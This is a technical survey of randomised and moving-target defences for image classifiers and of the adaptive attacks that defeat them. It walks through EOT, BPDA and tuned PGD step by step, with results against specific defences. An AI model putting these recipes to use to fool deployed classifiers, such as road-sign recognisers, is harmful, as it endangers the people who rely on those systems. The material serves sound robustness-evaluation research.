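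Amich and Eshete considered adversarially training the base model before making the students, but every student would then inherit its lower clean accuracy. Adversarially training all the students would similarly reduce clean accuracy. If only some students are trained this way, the pool contains some models better suited to clean inputs and others better suited to adversarial ones, but Morphence must be able to pick the right one for each input.

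Amich and Eshete measured an average transferability rate to test whether the second step makes the students differ. For each ordered pair of students, they calculated what share of the adversarial examples that fooled the first also fooled the second, then averaged over all pairs. They used pools of four students and left out adversarial training. The table gives the rates as percentages.

| Attack and dataset | All students retrained on the same images | Each student retrained on different transformations |
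|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST | 88 | 80 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 95 | 86 |
| SPSA, MNIST | 52 | 40 |
| SPSA, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 78 |

The transformations help, but on CIFAR-10 more than three quarters of the examples still transfer under both attacks. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that the reduction isn't enough, especially on that dataset. Adversarially training only some of the four students lowered the transfer rate further. The rate was lowest with two students trained this way on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, and it rose again when all four were, presumably because the students had become more alike.

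### How Morphence answers a query and replaces the pool

Morphence runs every student on each incoming image and returns the label from the most confident student, the one that assigns the highest probability to any single label. Amich and Eshete chose this over a random draw, which might pick an unsuitable student, and over a majority vote, in which adversarially trained students could outvote more accurate ones on clean images. This method requires ten classifications per query instead of one.

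Morphence returns the answer of its most confident student. This rule works if students are most confident on the kind of input they were trained for, but an adversarial example can exploit it. If nine students correctly label a picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.80, and an attack pushes the tenth to answer "dog" with 0.95, Morphence returns "dog". Attacks that maximise the loss, such as PGD, tend to produce confident mistakes of this kind.

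The rule is also deterministic. Randomness enters when Morphence makes the students, although Amich and Eshete describe the pool as introducing randomness into the answers. Once a pool is in service, the same image should get the same answer until the pool expires, so an attacker faces a fixed, if complicated, classifier during that time.

Replacement is therefore essential to the movement. After $Q_{\max}$ queries, Morphence retires the whole pool and brings in another that it has generated in advance. Amich and Eshete want $Q_{\max}$ to be as low as possible, but the store of waiting pools must not run out. If there are $K$ pools in the store, each query takes time $T_q$ and a new pool takes time $T_n$ to build, the condition is

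$$K\,Q_{\max}\,T_q > T_n .$$

If building a pool takes an hour, a query takes a hundredth of a second and five pools are waiting, then $Q_{\max}$ must exceed 3,600 / (5 × 0.01) = 72,000 queries. At about that limit, the system would use up the five pools in an hour and build one more. With only one pool in the store, the limit would have to rise to 360,000 queries, or one hour of traffic. A store of pools thus lets the system switch pools quickly for a while, but in the long run a busy service can't replace pools faster than it can build them.

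Amich and Eshete avoided this constraint in their experiments by making five pools beforehand and setting $Q_{\max}$ to 1,000, so each pool classified 1,000 of the 5,000 test images. They also tested whether successful SPSA examples still worked after a replacement. Most failed on MNIST, but most still worked on CIFAR-10.

### The detector in Morphence-2.0

Morphence-2.0 changes how the system picks a student. It first checks whether the image looks unusual compared with the training data. It sends unusual images to the $p$ adversarially trained students and all others to the remaining $n-p$, then returns the prediction of the most confident student in the chosen group. Amich and colleagues based this design on earlier evidence that most adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of the training images.

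The detector, an existing method called SSD, needs neither labels nor adversarial examples for its training. A neural network learns to turn images into lists of features by learning to tell individual images apart, and SSD then groups the features of the training images into clusters. It scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from them. For a feature list $z$ and a cluster with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this distance is

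$$M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)} .$$

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a point 5 units from its centre is ordinary in the first direction but very unusual in the second.

Amich and colleagues treated an image as suspicious if its score exceeded a chosen percentile of the scores for clean images. They didn't use the highest clean score as the threshold because a few odd but harmless images score as high as most adversarial examples. At the 95th percentile, the detector flags the most unusual 5% of the clean images used for tuning, and at the 90th it flags 10%. A lower threshold catches more attacks but sends more clean images to students that are worse at classifying them.

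The designers identified a useful range of percentiles by comparing clean CIFAR-10 images with FGSM examples. The stated limit on the changes was as large as 0.3, so those examples may have been easier to detect than ones with smaller changes.

On CIFAR-10, the detector in Morphence-2.0 increased the share of adversarial examples sent to adversarially trained students. The original Morphence sent those students only 42% of FGSM examples and almost no PGD examples. Morphence-2.0 sent them every FGSM example. It also sent them 44% of PGD examples with the threshold at the 95th percentile and 100% with it at the 90th. On MNIST, the detector separated clean images from FGSM and PGD examples without error at both thresholds.

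On CIFAR-10, nine of Morphence-2.0's ten students were adversarially trained, which left only one for images that seemed normal. An attacker who could keep an adversarial example below the detector's threshold would therefore face that single network until the next replacement.

### The gains that Morphence's designers report

Amich and colleagues compared both versions of Morphence with a fixed, adversarially trained model. They made the FGSM, PGD and C&W examples with full access to the base model, and the SPSA examples by querying Morphence itself. The two tables below give accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the change from the undefended model in percentage points.

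**MNIST**

| Attack | Adversarially trained | Morphence, p = 5 | Morphence-2.0, 95th percentile | Morphence-2.0, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.17 (−2.55) | 99.04 (−0.68) | 99.58 (−0.14) | 99.58 (−0.14) |
| FGSM | 42.38 (+32.40) | 71.43 (+61.45) | 86.48 (+76.50) | 86.48 (+76.50) |
| PGD | 4.14 (+3.84) | 58.02 (+57.72) | 94.08 (+93.78) | 94.08 (+93.78) |
| C&W | 0.00 (0.00) | 97.75 (+97.75) | 92.28 (+92.28) | 96.41 (+96.41) |
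| SPSA | 59.43 (+30.39) | 97.77 (+68.73) | 98.07 (+69.03) | 98.62 (+69.58) |

**CIFAR-10**

| Attack | Adversarially trained | Morphence, p = 8 | Morphence, p = 9 | Morphence-2.0, 95th percentile | Morphence-2.0, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.37 (−8.26) | 84.64 (+1.01) | 82.65 (−0.98) | 83.34 (−0.29) | 79.44 (−4.19) |
| FGSM | 36.62 (+16.64) | 36.44 (+16.46) | 38.78 (+18.80) | 46.82 (+26.84) | 46.82 (+26.84) |
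| PGD | 14.47 (+4.34) | 10.14 (+0.01) | 10.28 (+0.15) | 28.19 (+18.06) | 52.04 (+41.91) |
| C&W | 1.34 (+0.09) | 44.50 (+43.25) | 40.91 (+39.66) | 45.08 (+43.83) | 44.67 (+43.42) |
| SPSA | 59.08 (+20.12) | 60.85 (+21.89) | 62.83 (+23.87) | 70.06 (+31.10) | 75.13 (+36.17) |

At face value, the gains are large and the loss in clean accuracy is small. Averaged over the four attacks on MNIST, the original Morphence beats adversarial training by about 55 points, and Morphence-2.0 beats it by about 67. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than 8 points, while the original Morphence stays within about a point of the undefended model. Morphence-2.0 also stays within about a point at the 95th percentile, but it loses about 4 points at the 90th, where its accuracy under PGD is highest.

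The biggest exception is PGD on CIFAR-10. The original Morphence scores 10.14% or 10.28%, depending on $p$, which is about the same as no defence. Yet eight or nine of the ten students in those pools had been adversarially trained on PGD examples. Amich and colleagues blame the choice of student, since almost all the PGD examples went to ordinarily trained ones. A single ordinarily trained student was enough to undo the pool's defence if it was the most confident.

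This result also contradicts their claim that both versions of Morphence are more robust than adversarial training across all attacks on both datasets. The original Morphence does about 4 points worse than the adversarially trained model under PGD on CIFAR-10, and with $p=8$ it is also slightly behind under FGSM. Morphence-2.0 does beat the adversarially trained model in every row.

That model may be weak, however. On MNIST, its training examples came from both PGD and C&W, yet its accuracy is only 4.14% under PGD and zero under C&W, so the training seems to have largely failed against those attacks. One possible cause is that Amich and Eshete set an L∞ limit of 0.5 for the training examples, which is large enough to erase the digits when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Beating this model by 55 points doesn't show that Morphence would beat a well-trained one.

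Amich and colleagues credit the C&W gains to the moving target, because C&W examples that fool the base model seldom transfer to the students. However, the rise from about 10% to 52% under PGD on CIFAR-10 most likely comes from the detector, since Morphence-2.0 builds and replaces its pools in the same way as the original.

### fMTD: a vote among models made after deployment

Song and colleagues designed their defence, fMTD (fork moving target defence), for small computers in products such as cars. Each device makes its own models.

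Song and colleagues first measured how well adversarial examples transfer to a newly trained network with the same architecture. The examples, made with C&W at $\kappa=0$, all fooled the original network. Against the new network, 6.72% succeeded on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.17% on a collection of German road signs. The CIFAR-10 rate rose with larger distortions, but they kept $\kappa=0$ for their main tests because people notice larger changes more easily. That choice also favours the defence, because C&W examples transfer least at that setting.

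A 17% success rate is too high for a safety system that relies on one new model, so fMTD uses up to 20. A device makes each new model, or "fork", by adding noise to the factory model and retraining it on the original training data. The noise for each weight matrix is drawn uniformly between $w$ times the matrix's smallest entry and $w$ times its largest. For example, if the weights run from −0.5 to 0.4 and $w=0.2$, each weight shifts by between −0.1 and 0.08. Retraining took 11 to 18 passes through the data, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. An NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer board with a graphics processor, made 20 forks for the road signs in about 45 minutes. An electric car could do this while charging overnight and replace its oldest forks with the new ones.

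Every fork classifies each image, and fMTD outputs the most common label. It also uses disagreement among the forks to detect adversarial images. In the strictest setting, it flags an image as adversarial unless every fork gives the same label. It can then still use the most common label or ask a person, such as the driver, to identify the sign.

Voting and detection support each other because the attacks that escape detection mostly fail. Song and colleagues gave adversarial examples to sets of 20 newly trained models. The models disagreed on 51% of the examples, which the defence would have detected. In 99.5% of the remaining cases, every model gave the correct label.

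A vote could be very effective if the models' mistakes were independent. An example with a 17.3% chance of fooling each of 20 models would then fool more than half of them less than once in 5,000 attempts. In practice, models that share an architecture and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and forks of one factory model have even more in common. With forks and $w=0.3$, fMTD answered correctly on 98% of the adversarial examples for CIFAR-10, so it failed on about one in 50. It also reached 98% on the road signs, with $w=0.5$. Results on MNIST were noticeably worse with forks but close to 100% with models trained from scratch, which again suggests that the forks had too much in common with the factory model.

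All the examples had fooled the factory model, so the undefended accuracy is zero and the 98% is also the gain over that baseline. However, this result comes from a narrow set of images, because Song and colleagues took one test image from each class and made a targeted example from it for every other class. The CIFAR-10 examples are therefore all variants of ten photographs.

The alarm is useful only if it seldom goes off for clean images. With 20 forks and the strictest setting, it went off for more than 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Accepting an image when more than 60% of the forks agreed lowered the false-alarm rate to between 5% and 10%. The trade-off was better for road signs. With false alarms on 4% of clean images and a person deciding the flagged cases, accuracy was above 99% on clean signs and close to 100% on adversarial ones, assuming the person never makes a mistake. In a further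 test on American Sign Language hand signs, fMTD resisted 81.3% of attacks by itself and 100% with a person's help.

Running 20 networks for every image is slow, so Song and colleagues also tested a version that starts with three randomly chosen forks and adds more only if they disagree. In the strictest setting, it needed an average of 4.1 forks for a clean road sign and 13.4 for an adversarial one. Since attacks are rare, most images would take far less computation than a full vote.

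Song and colleagues leave attacks designed to defeat fMTD itself outside their threat model and suggest them as future research. Their results therefore support the specific claim that C&W examples made with minimal distortion on a stolen factory model usually fail against the forks. They don't show how fMTD would fare against an attacker who used the published procedure to train their own set of forks and looked for changes that fooled most of them. Song and colleagues raise a similar objection to MTDeep, an earlier defence that picks one of a few networks at random. They call it a weak form of moving target because an attacker who knows all the networks might find an example that fools every one.

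### EI-MTD and a use outside images

EI-MTD, which Yaguan Qian and colleagues proposed in 2020, also targets small devices but does the computationally intensive training elsewhere. As Amich and Eshete describe it, an accurate "teacher" network in the cloud trains several smaller students through distillation, in which the students learn from the teacher's outputs, and an extra training term encourages them to differ. The device then switches among the students according to a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a probability of using each model and an attacker of uncertain type then chooses the best response. The choice of student is therefore random, whereas Morphence uses confidence and fMTD uses a vote. Amich and Eshete mainly criticise EI-MTD for adversarially training the model from which the students derive, the option they rejected for Morphence.

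Moving-target defences have also been proposed outside image classification. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, use a pool of neural networks to detect falsified measurements from an electricity grid, and report up to 94.2% accuracy against attacks designed to fool such detectors. They consider the pool insufficient by itself, so they also change the electrical properties of the transmission lines to make an attacker's knowledge of the grid go out of date too. With both defences, they report accuracy above 99%.

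## The critics' case for attacks built against the defence

Song and colleagues left it to future research to test their defence against attacks designed to defeat it, and most of the gains that other designers report were also measured against standard attacks. Critics object that this leaves out the most important attack, because someone who knows how a defence works will design an attack to get past it. They argue that a claim of robustness must hold against the best attack allowed by the threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can do.

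Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) set out the usual threat model for white-box claims in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker has the network's weights and a full description of the defence. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows how likely each choice is, but not which one the defence will make when it classifies the finished image. An adaptive attack is designed with this knowledge, after the defence is final. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) used Kerckhoffs's principle to justify the same rule in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, and criticised evaluations in which the attacker knew nothing of the random transformations.

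One successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness, but a list of failed attacks can't prove the claim, because the designer has to show that no attack succeeds.

### Why a single gradient misleads

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences that by design deprive the attacker of useful gradients without eliminating the adversarial examples. Some use an operation that has no usable gradient, and others use a chain of computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. A randomised defence gives the attacker a different gradient on every draw.

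The effect appears in a small made-up defence that draws one of three linear classifiers for each query, with equal probability. Their weights are $A=(-2,4,4)$, $B=(4,-2,4)$ and $C=(4,4,-2)$. A classifier is correct when its score is positive. The input scores 0.5 on all three, and the attacker may change each entry of the input by up to 0.1.

| Change to the input | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
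|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FGSM with A's gradient: (+0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| FGSM with the average gradient: (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An attacker who draws A and follows its gradient fools A but makes B and C more confident in the right answer, so the defence would be right on two queries out of three. Any one of these classifiers used alone would always be wrong under FGSM, so an evaluator would report a gain of 67 points over the undefended baseline. The real gain is zero, because the change in the last row fools all three.

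### Expectation over transformation

The attacker in the last row used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the defence's random choices. Suppose the defence applies transformation $t_i$ with probability $p_i$ before the classifier $f$ sees the image. The average output is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(t(x))]=\nabla\sum_i p_i f(t_i(x))=\sum_i p_i\nabla f(t_i(x))=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(t(x))].$$

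The left-hand side is the direction the attacker wants because it changes the average answer most. The attacker can estimate the right-hand side one draw at a time. The identity also holds for continuous distributions under mild smoothness conditions, provided that the probabilities don't depend on $x$. It also holds when each draw selects a different model from a pool.

Combined with PGD, the attack runs as follows.

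1. Start from the image or from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Draw $m$ settings of the defence's random choices.
3. For each setting, compute the gradient of the loss through the whole defence.
4. Average the $m$ gradients, take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of the signs, and project back into the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 with fresh draws, for $k$ steps in all.
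6. Test the finished image on new draws that played no part in making it.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{i+1}=\Pi\Big(x^i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x^i)),y\big)\Big)\Big).$$

The attack requires $k\times m$ gradient computations. As with SPSA, the typical error of the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

An attacker with limited computing power has to choose between more draws per step and more steps. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result that, for smooth and convex problems, the error remaining after $T$ noisy steps is of the order of $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt T$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in each gradient. Averaging over $m$ draws divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt m$, so the noise term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{mT}$.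 This depends only on the total number of gradients, $mT$, so taking many small steps with one draw each could work about as well as averaging over several draws per step.

In the three-classifier example, PGD with one draw per step moves the first entry up when it draws A and down when it draws B or C. On average, the entry moves down by a third of a step. With steps of 0.01, it would reach its limit of −0.1 in about 30 steps, as would the other two entries. The result is only a rough guide to real attacks, because neural networks are not convex and PGD keeps only the signs of the gradients.

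### What EOT did to the defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, using attacks within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

The table lists three whose answers vary by chance.

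| Defence | What varies | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues), ImageNet | Which pixels it drops and restores, or which clean patches it rebuilds the image from | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues), ImageNet | The image's size and position in a larger frame | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | Which of the network's internal activations it sets to zero | single-step attack only | 0% |

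Xie and colleagues had tested an adaptive attack by making adversarial examples against a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. The examples worked on those patterns but often failed on others. The team dismissed an attack on the full range as "computationally impossible". But the defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to at most 330 pixels and places it in a frame of 331, which allows only 12,528 combinations of size and position. The successful attack sampled 30 new combinations at each step, so it didn't need to try them all.

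For activation pruning, ten random draws per attack step were enough to reduce accuracy to 9% with an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to zero with 0.031 (about 8/255).

Guo and colleagues' transformations are random, and some also have no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues got around the missing gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get an answer, then replaces the defence with a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. If the defence barely changes the image, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but good enough when the attack takes many steps.

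Arnab and colleagues found similar results in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Random JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey all protected the network well against an attack that ignored them. When the attack averaged gradients over ten random draws of the transformation, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and colour changes and conversion to grey did not help at all.

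Many of these defences could be broken without EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated published attacks on five randomised defences with only one random draw per step, adjusting the step size and the number of steps. The attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against resizing and padding, the attack used 200 gradient computations per image and matched the 100% success that the original attack had achieved with 30,000. Plain PGD with suitable settings would therefore have exposed most of these defences, which suggests that the designers' tests failed because of poorly chosen attack settings rather than the difficulty of handling randomness.

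Extra draws per step start to help the attack when the defence's randomness is large. Gao and colleagues tested classifiers that add heavy Gaussian noise to the image, using attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, an attack that took 100 steps with ten noise draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while one that took 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8%.

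### Barrage of Random Transforms

One response to EOT is to add more randomness, as Raff and colleagues did with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). BaRT applies many randomly chosen changes, including cropping, blurring, noise and compression, to each image in random order. They reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of earlier defences. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and tested BaRT with EOT and BPDA, which in 2019 looked like a proper adaptive attack.

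Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and changed only how the attack obtained its gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and a dash means the combination does not apply.

| Source of the gradients | All transformations | Only those with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
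| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.24 | – |
| Exact gradients throughout | – | 26.06 |

Using the imitation networks worked less well than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel in these networks can depend only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it. Cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move its contents much further than that, so the networks can't reproduce this transformation. The networks had also trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones during the attack. And because BaRT chains its transformations, one bad imitation can ruin the gradient for the whole chain.

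Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type they could, using 33 transformations, all with exact gradients, and tuning the settings automatically for robustness. On Imagenette, the defence kept 70.79% accuracy under the ordinary EOT attack but only 6.34% under a stronger attack.

The stronger attack made three changes. First, it averaged the logits over several draws, then raised the highest-scoring wrong class above the right one. The defence also averages the classifier's outputs over draws before it chooses a label, whereas ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Second, the attack gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, which tend to vary less between draws. Third, it used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The attacks whose gradients varied least between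 draws were the most effective. Momentum without the new loss left accuracy at 23%, and the other two changes without momentum left it at 51%.

Using EOT doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Neither does using AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks that RobustBench uses, which left accuracy at 85.46% even with ten draws per step. Its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which is efficient against a fixed model. But a randomised model may misclassify an example only because of an unlucky draw, and the same example will often fail to fool the model on the next draw.

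These are the final figures beside an undefended network and two adversarially trained ones. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Model | Imagenette, no attack | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.41 | 0.00 | 95.10 | 0.00 |
| Random transformations | 89.04 | 6.34 | 81.12 | 29.91 |
| Adversarial training | 78.25 | 37.10 | 81.90 | 45.30 |
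| TRADES | 87.43 | 33.19 | 81.26 | 46.89 |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations kept a 30-point gain over the undefended network under the strongest attack, though a better attack could shrink that gain. But adversarial training did 15 points better with a fixed network and about the same accuracy on clean images.

### Falling to the baseline

By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defences against their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one below what had been claimed. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence.

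For most of the thirteen defences, the critics' attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model, which means the defence added nothing. The critics did not aim to reduce accuracy to zero. Refuting the whole claim requires accuracy to fall almost to zero when the baseline is an ordinarily trained network, but much less far when the defence starts from an adversarially trained one.

Mixup Inference blends the incoming image with randomly chosen other images and averages the network's answers. Its designers' adaptive attack averaged several adversarial examples made by ordinary attacks, so no gradient passed through the blending. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over the random blending, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57% to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without blending, so the defence's contribution shrank from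 14.5 points to 1.4.

For defences against minimal changes, the critics compared how much an attack had to alter an image with and without the defence. One such defence keeps only an image's strongest frequency components, to remove changes that affect only a few pixels. The median attack on it needed to alter 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model in earlier work.

Another defence, The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to an image and looks for suspicious changes in the logits. Under noise, the logits of C&W examples change too much and those of PGD examples too little, so the detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues made examples whose logits matched those of a clean image from another class. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and adding EOT reduced it to zero.

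ME-Net, which randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The attack did no better when the critics removed the reconstruction step, so they concluded that the trained network was itself somewhat robust. If so, the random step added no robustness at test time, although it may have helped during training.

Tramèr and colleagues also warn against treating their attacks as a new standard test. For any given attack, they argue, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. The Morphence papers illustrate the problem from the other side, because a fixed list of FGSM, PGD, C&W and SPSA shows mainly how a defence fares against that list. (Three of the thirteen defences combine several models, and direct tests of such pools come later.)

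### Robustness that comes from mistakes

Gao and colleagues proposed that random transformations help because they cause errors in a classifier that wasn't trained on transformed images. These errors disrupt the attack but also lower clean accuracy. Designers then retrain the classifier on transformed images to recover the accuracy, but it learns to ignore the transformations, so they no longer protect it.

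They prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean +1 or −1 depending on its class, and the undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$. The attacker can shift $x$ by $\varepsilon$. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$ before classifying. Retraining moves the decision boundary to account for the mean of the added number, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining noise.

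With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, their formulas give the following percentages.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift, not retrained | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

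Gao and colleagues define robustness by the middle column, which leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. By that measure the random shift helps, but the benefit disappears as clean accuracy recovers. The last column, which counts every input, shows no benefit at any stage. The middle column improves because the defence causes the classifier to get many inputs near the boundary wrong even without an attack, and those inputs are then left out.

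Experiments with real networks show a similar trade-off. When Gao and colleagues retrained a network on images processed by a reduced version of BaRT with up to six transformations, its accuracy on clean images recovered to above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The proof concerns random changes to one classifier's input, so it doesn't cover a pool of separately trained models, whose mistakes may differ for other reasons.

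### Diffusion purification

Designers still propose new versions of diffusion purification, a randomised defence. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns an incoming image $x$ into $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains. The noise should mask a small adversarial change but leave the content recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise, adding a little randomness at each step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

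The defence is hard to attack because computing an exact gradient through up to several hundred denoising steps takes a great deal of memory and time. The identity function is a poor substitute for these steps because a diffusion model noticeably alters even clean images, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one attack whose gradients worked no better than random noise. A second attack succeeded but could process only about 16 images a day on an A100 data-centre GPU.

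Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack with the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient using fewer computing resources but can overstate accuracy, as *NADD* (2026) notes. GDMP, a related defence, also uses the incoming image to guide the denoising. Its designers reported 90.10%, but their attack left out the diffusion model's gradients altogether.

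Researchers soon questioned these figures. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD was more effective than AutoAttack against such defences and recommended new tests. *DiffAttack* (2023) added loss terms at intermediate denoising steps, while *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients and averaged them over random draws.

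In *DiffBreak* (2024, last revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors even in the code that earlier researchers had used to compute exact gradients. Rounding made the gradient computation call the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from those that had produced the image. Standard tools also processed draws one after another, so evaluators had time for only a few. By running draws in parallel, Kassis and colleagues could use up to 128 per step on CIFAR-10.

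The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The starting figures differ because the researchers compared their results with different earlier tests.

| Defence | Re-evaluation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | *DiffAttack* | 70.64 | 46.88 |
| DiffPure | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | 70.64 | 55.96 |
| DiffPure | Kassis and colleagues | 62.11 | 48.05 |
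| GDMP | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | 90.10 | 40.97 |
| GDMP | Kassis and colleagues | 24.53 | 19.53 |
| MimicDiffusion | Kassis and colleagues | 92.67 | 25.78 |

MimicDiffusion had the largest drop. It starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance, so every useful gradient has to pass through the guidance. Computing those gradients requires second-order derivatives, which common software computes only if the programmer asks for them. According to Kassis and colleagues, the designers' attack therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. The change in scoring can't explain the drop, because the corrected figure comes from a majority vote over 128 purified copies, which is harder to fool than a single answer.

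DiffPure's accuracy did not fall to that of the undefended network. Several estimates are between 46% and 48%, including one of 46.84% that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites for PGD with EOT and full gradients. Kassis and colleagues used 256 test images, which gives a sampling uncertainty of about three points either way, so the small differences between these figures mean little. When they tested DiffPure with a majority vote over ten copies, accuracy was 39.45%. The figures depend considerably on how the evaluator counts random answers, as a later section explains.

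Part of DiffPure's remaining robustness may involve the trade-off Gao and colleagues describe. *ADBM* (2024) also describes the earlier tests of DiffPure as insufficient. It reports that adding more noise steadily raised DiffPure's robustness and lowered its clean accuracy.

Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies, but only by changing the threat model. Their attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of an L∞ budget. It therefore doesn't refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255, but it matters if the concern is whether people can see the changes. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard purifiers under the same kind of attack and much higher accuracy for its own. Given the record of earlier purifiers, the higher figure needs an independent test before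 anyone relies on it.

### The reply from practice

Designers can answer that few real attackers have white-box access. Companies seldom publish their models' weights, and the defence's random choices may be hidden too. Guo and colleagues considered hiding these choices particularly important to a strong defence. Song and colleagues go further and keep each car's models secret.

Gao and colleagues concede that random transformations hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can make few queries, because the noise disrupts the search. Athalye and colleagues allow designers to keep some things secret but want them to state whether the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training method, the training data and the distribution of the random choices, and whether the attacker can query the model and see scores or only labels. At a minimum, they argue, an attacker should know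 the architecture and training method and be able to make queries. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, because a defence that only slows each attack is no more robust.

That last demand is debatable. Song and colleagues say they want to make attacks harder, and a large enough increase in difficulty would deter some attackers. But a claim about difficulty needs testing as much as a claim about accuracy does. Xie and colleagues thought a full attack on their defence was impossible, but it took 200 gradient computations per image.

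Even when a designer has stated the weaker threat model, the defence should be judged against the best attack within it. Arnab and colleagues tested attackers who did not know which transformation the network used. Examples made for compression or blurring transferred poorly to a network that jittered colours or converted images to grey, while examples made for grey conversion transferred best overall. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on the attacker's guess, and an evaluator who tries only one poor guess will overstate the benefit.

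The same reasoning applies to fMTD. Under Song and colleagues' threat model, an attacker could generate a private set of models and average gradients over them, which is EOT with models instead of transformations.

Morphence raises a further problem because the critics' threat model hides only future random draws from the attacker. The models in Morphence's current pool came from past draws, which an attacker with query access can learn about until the pool expires.

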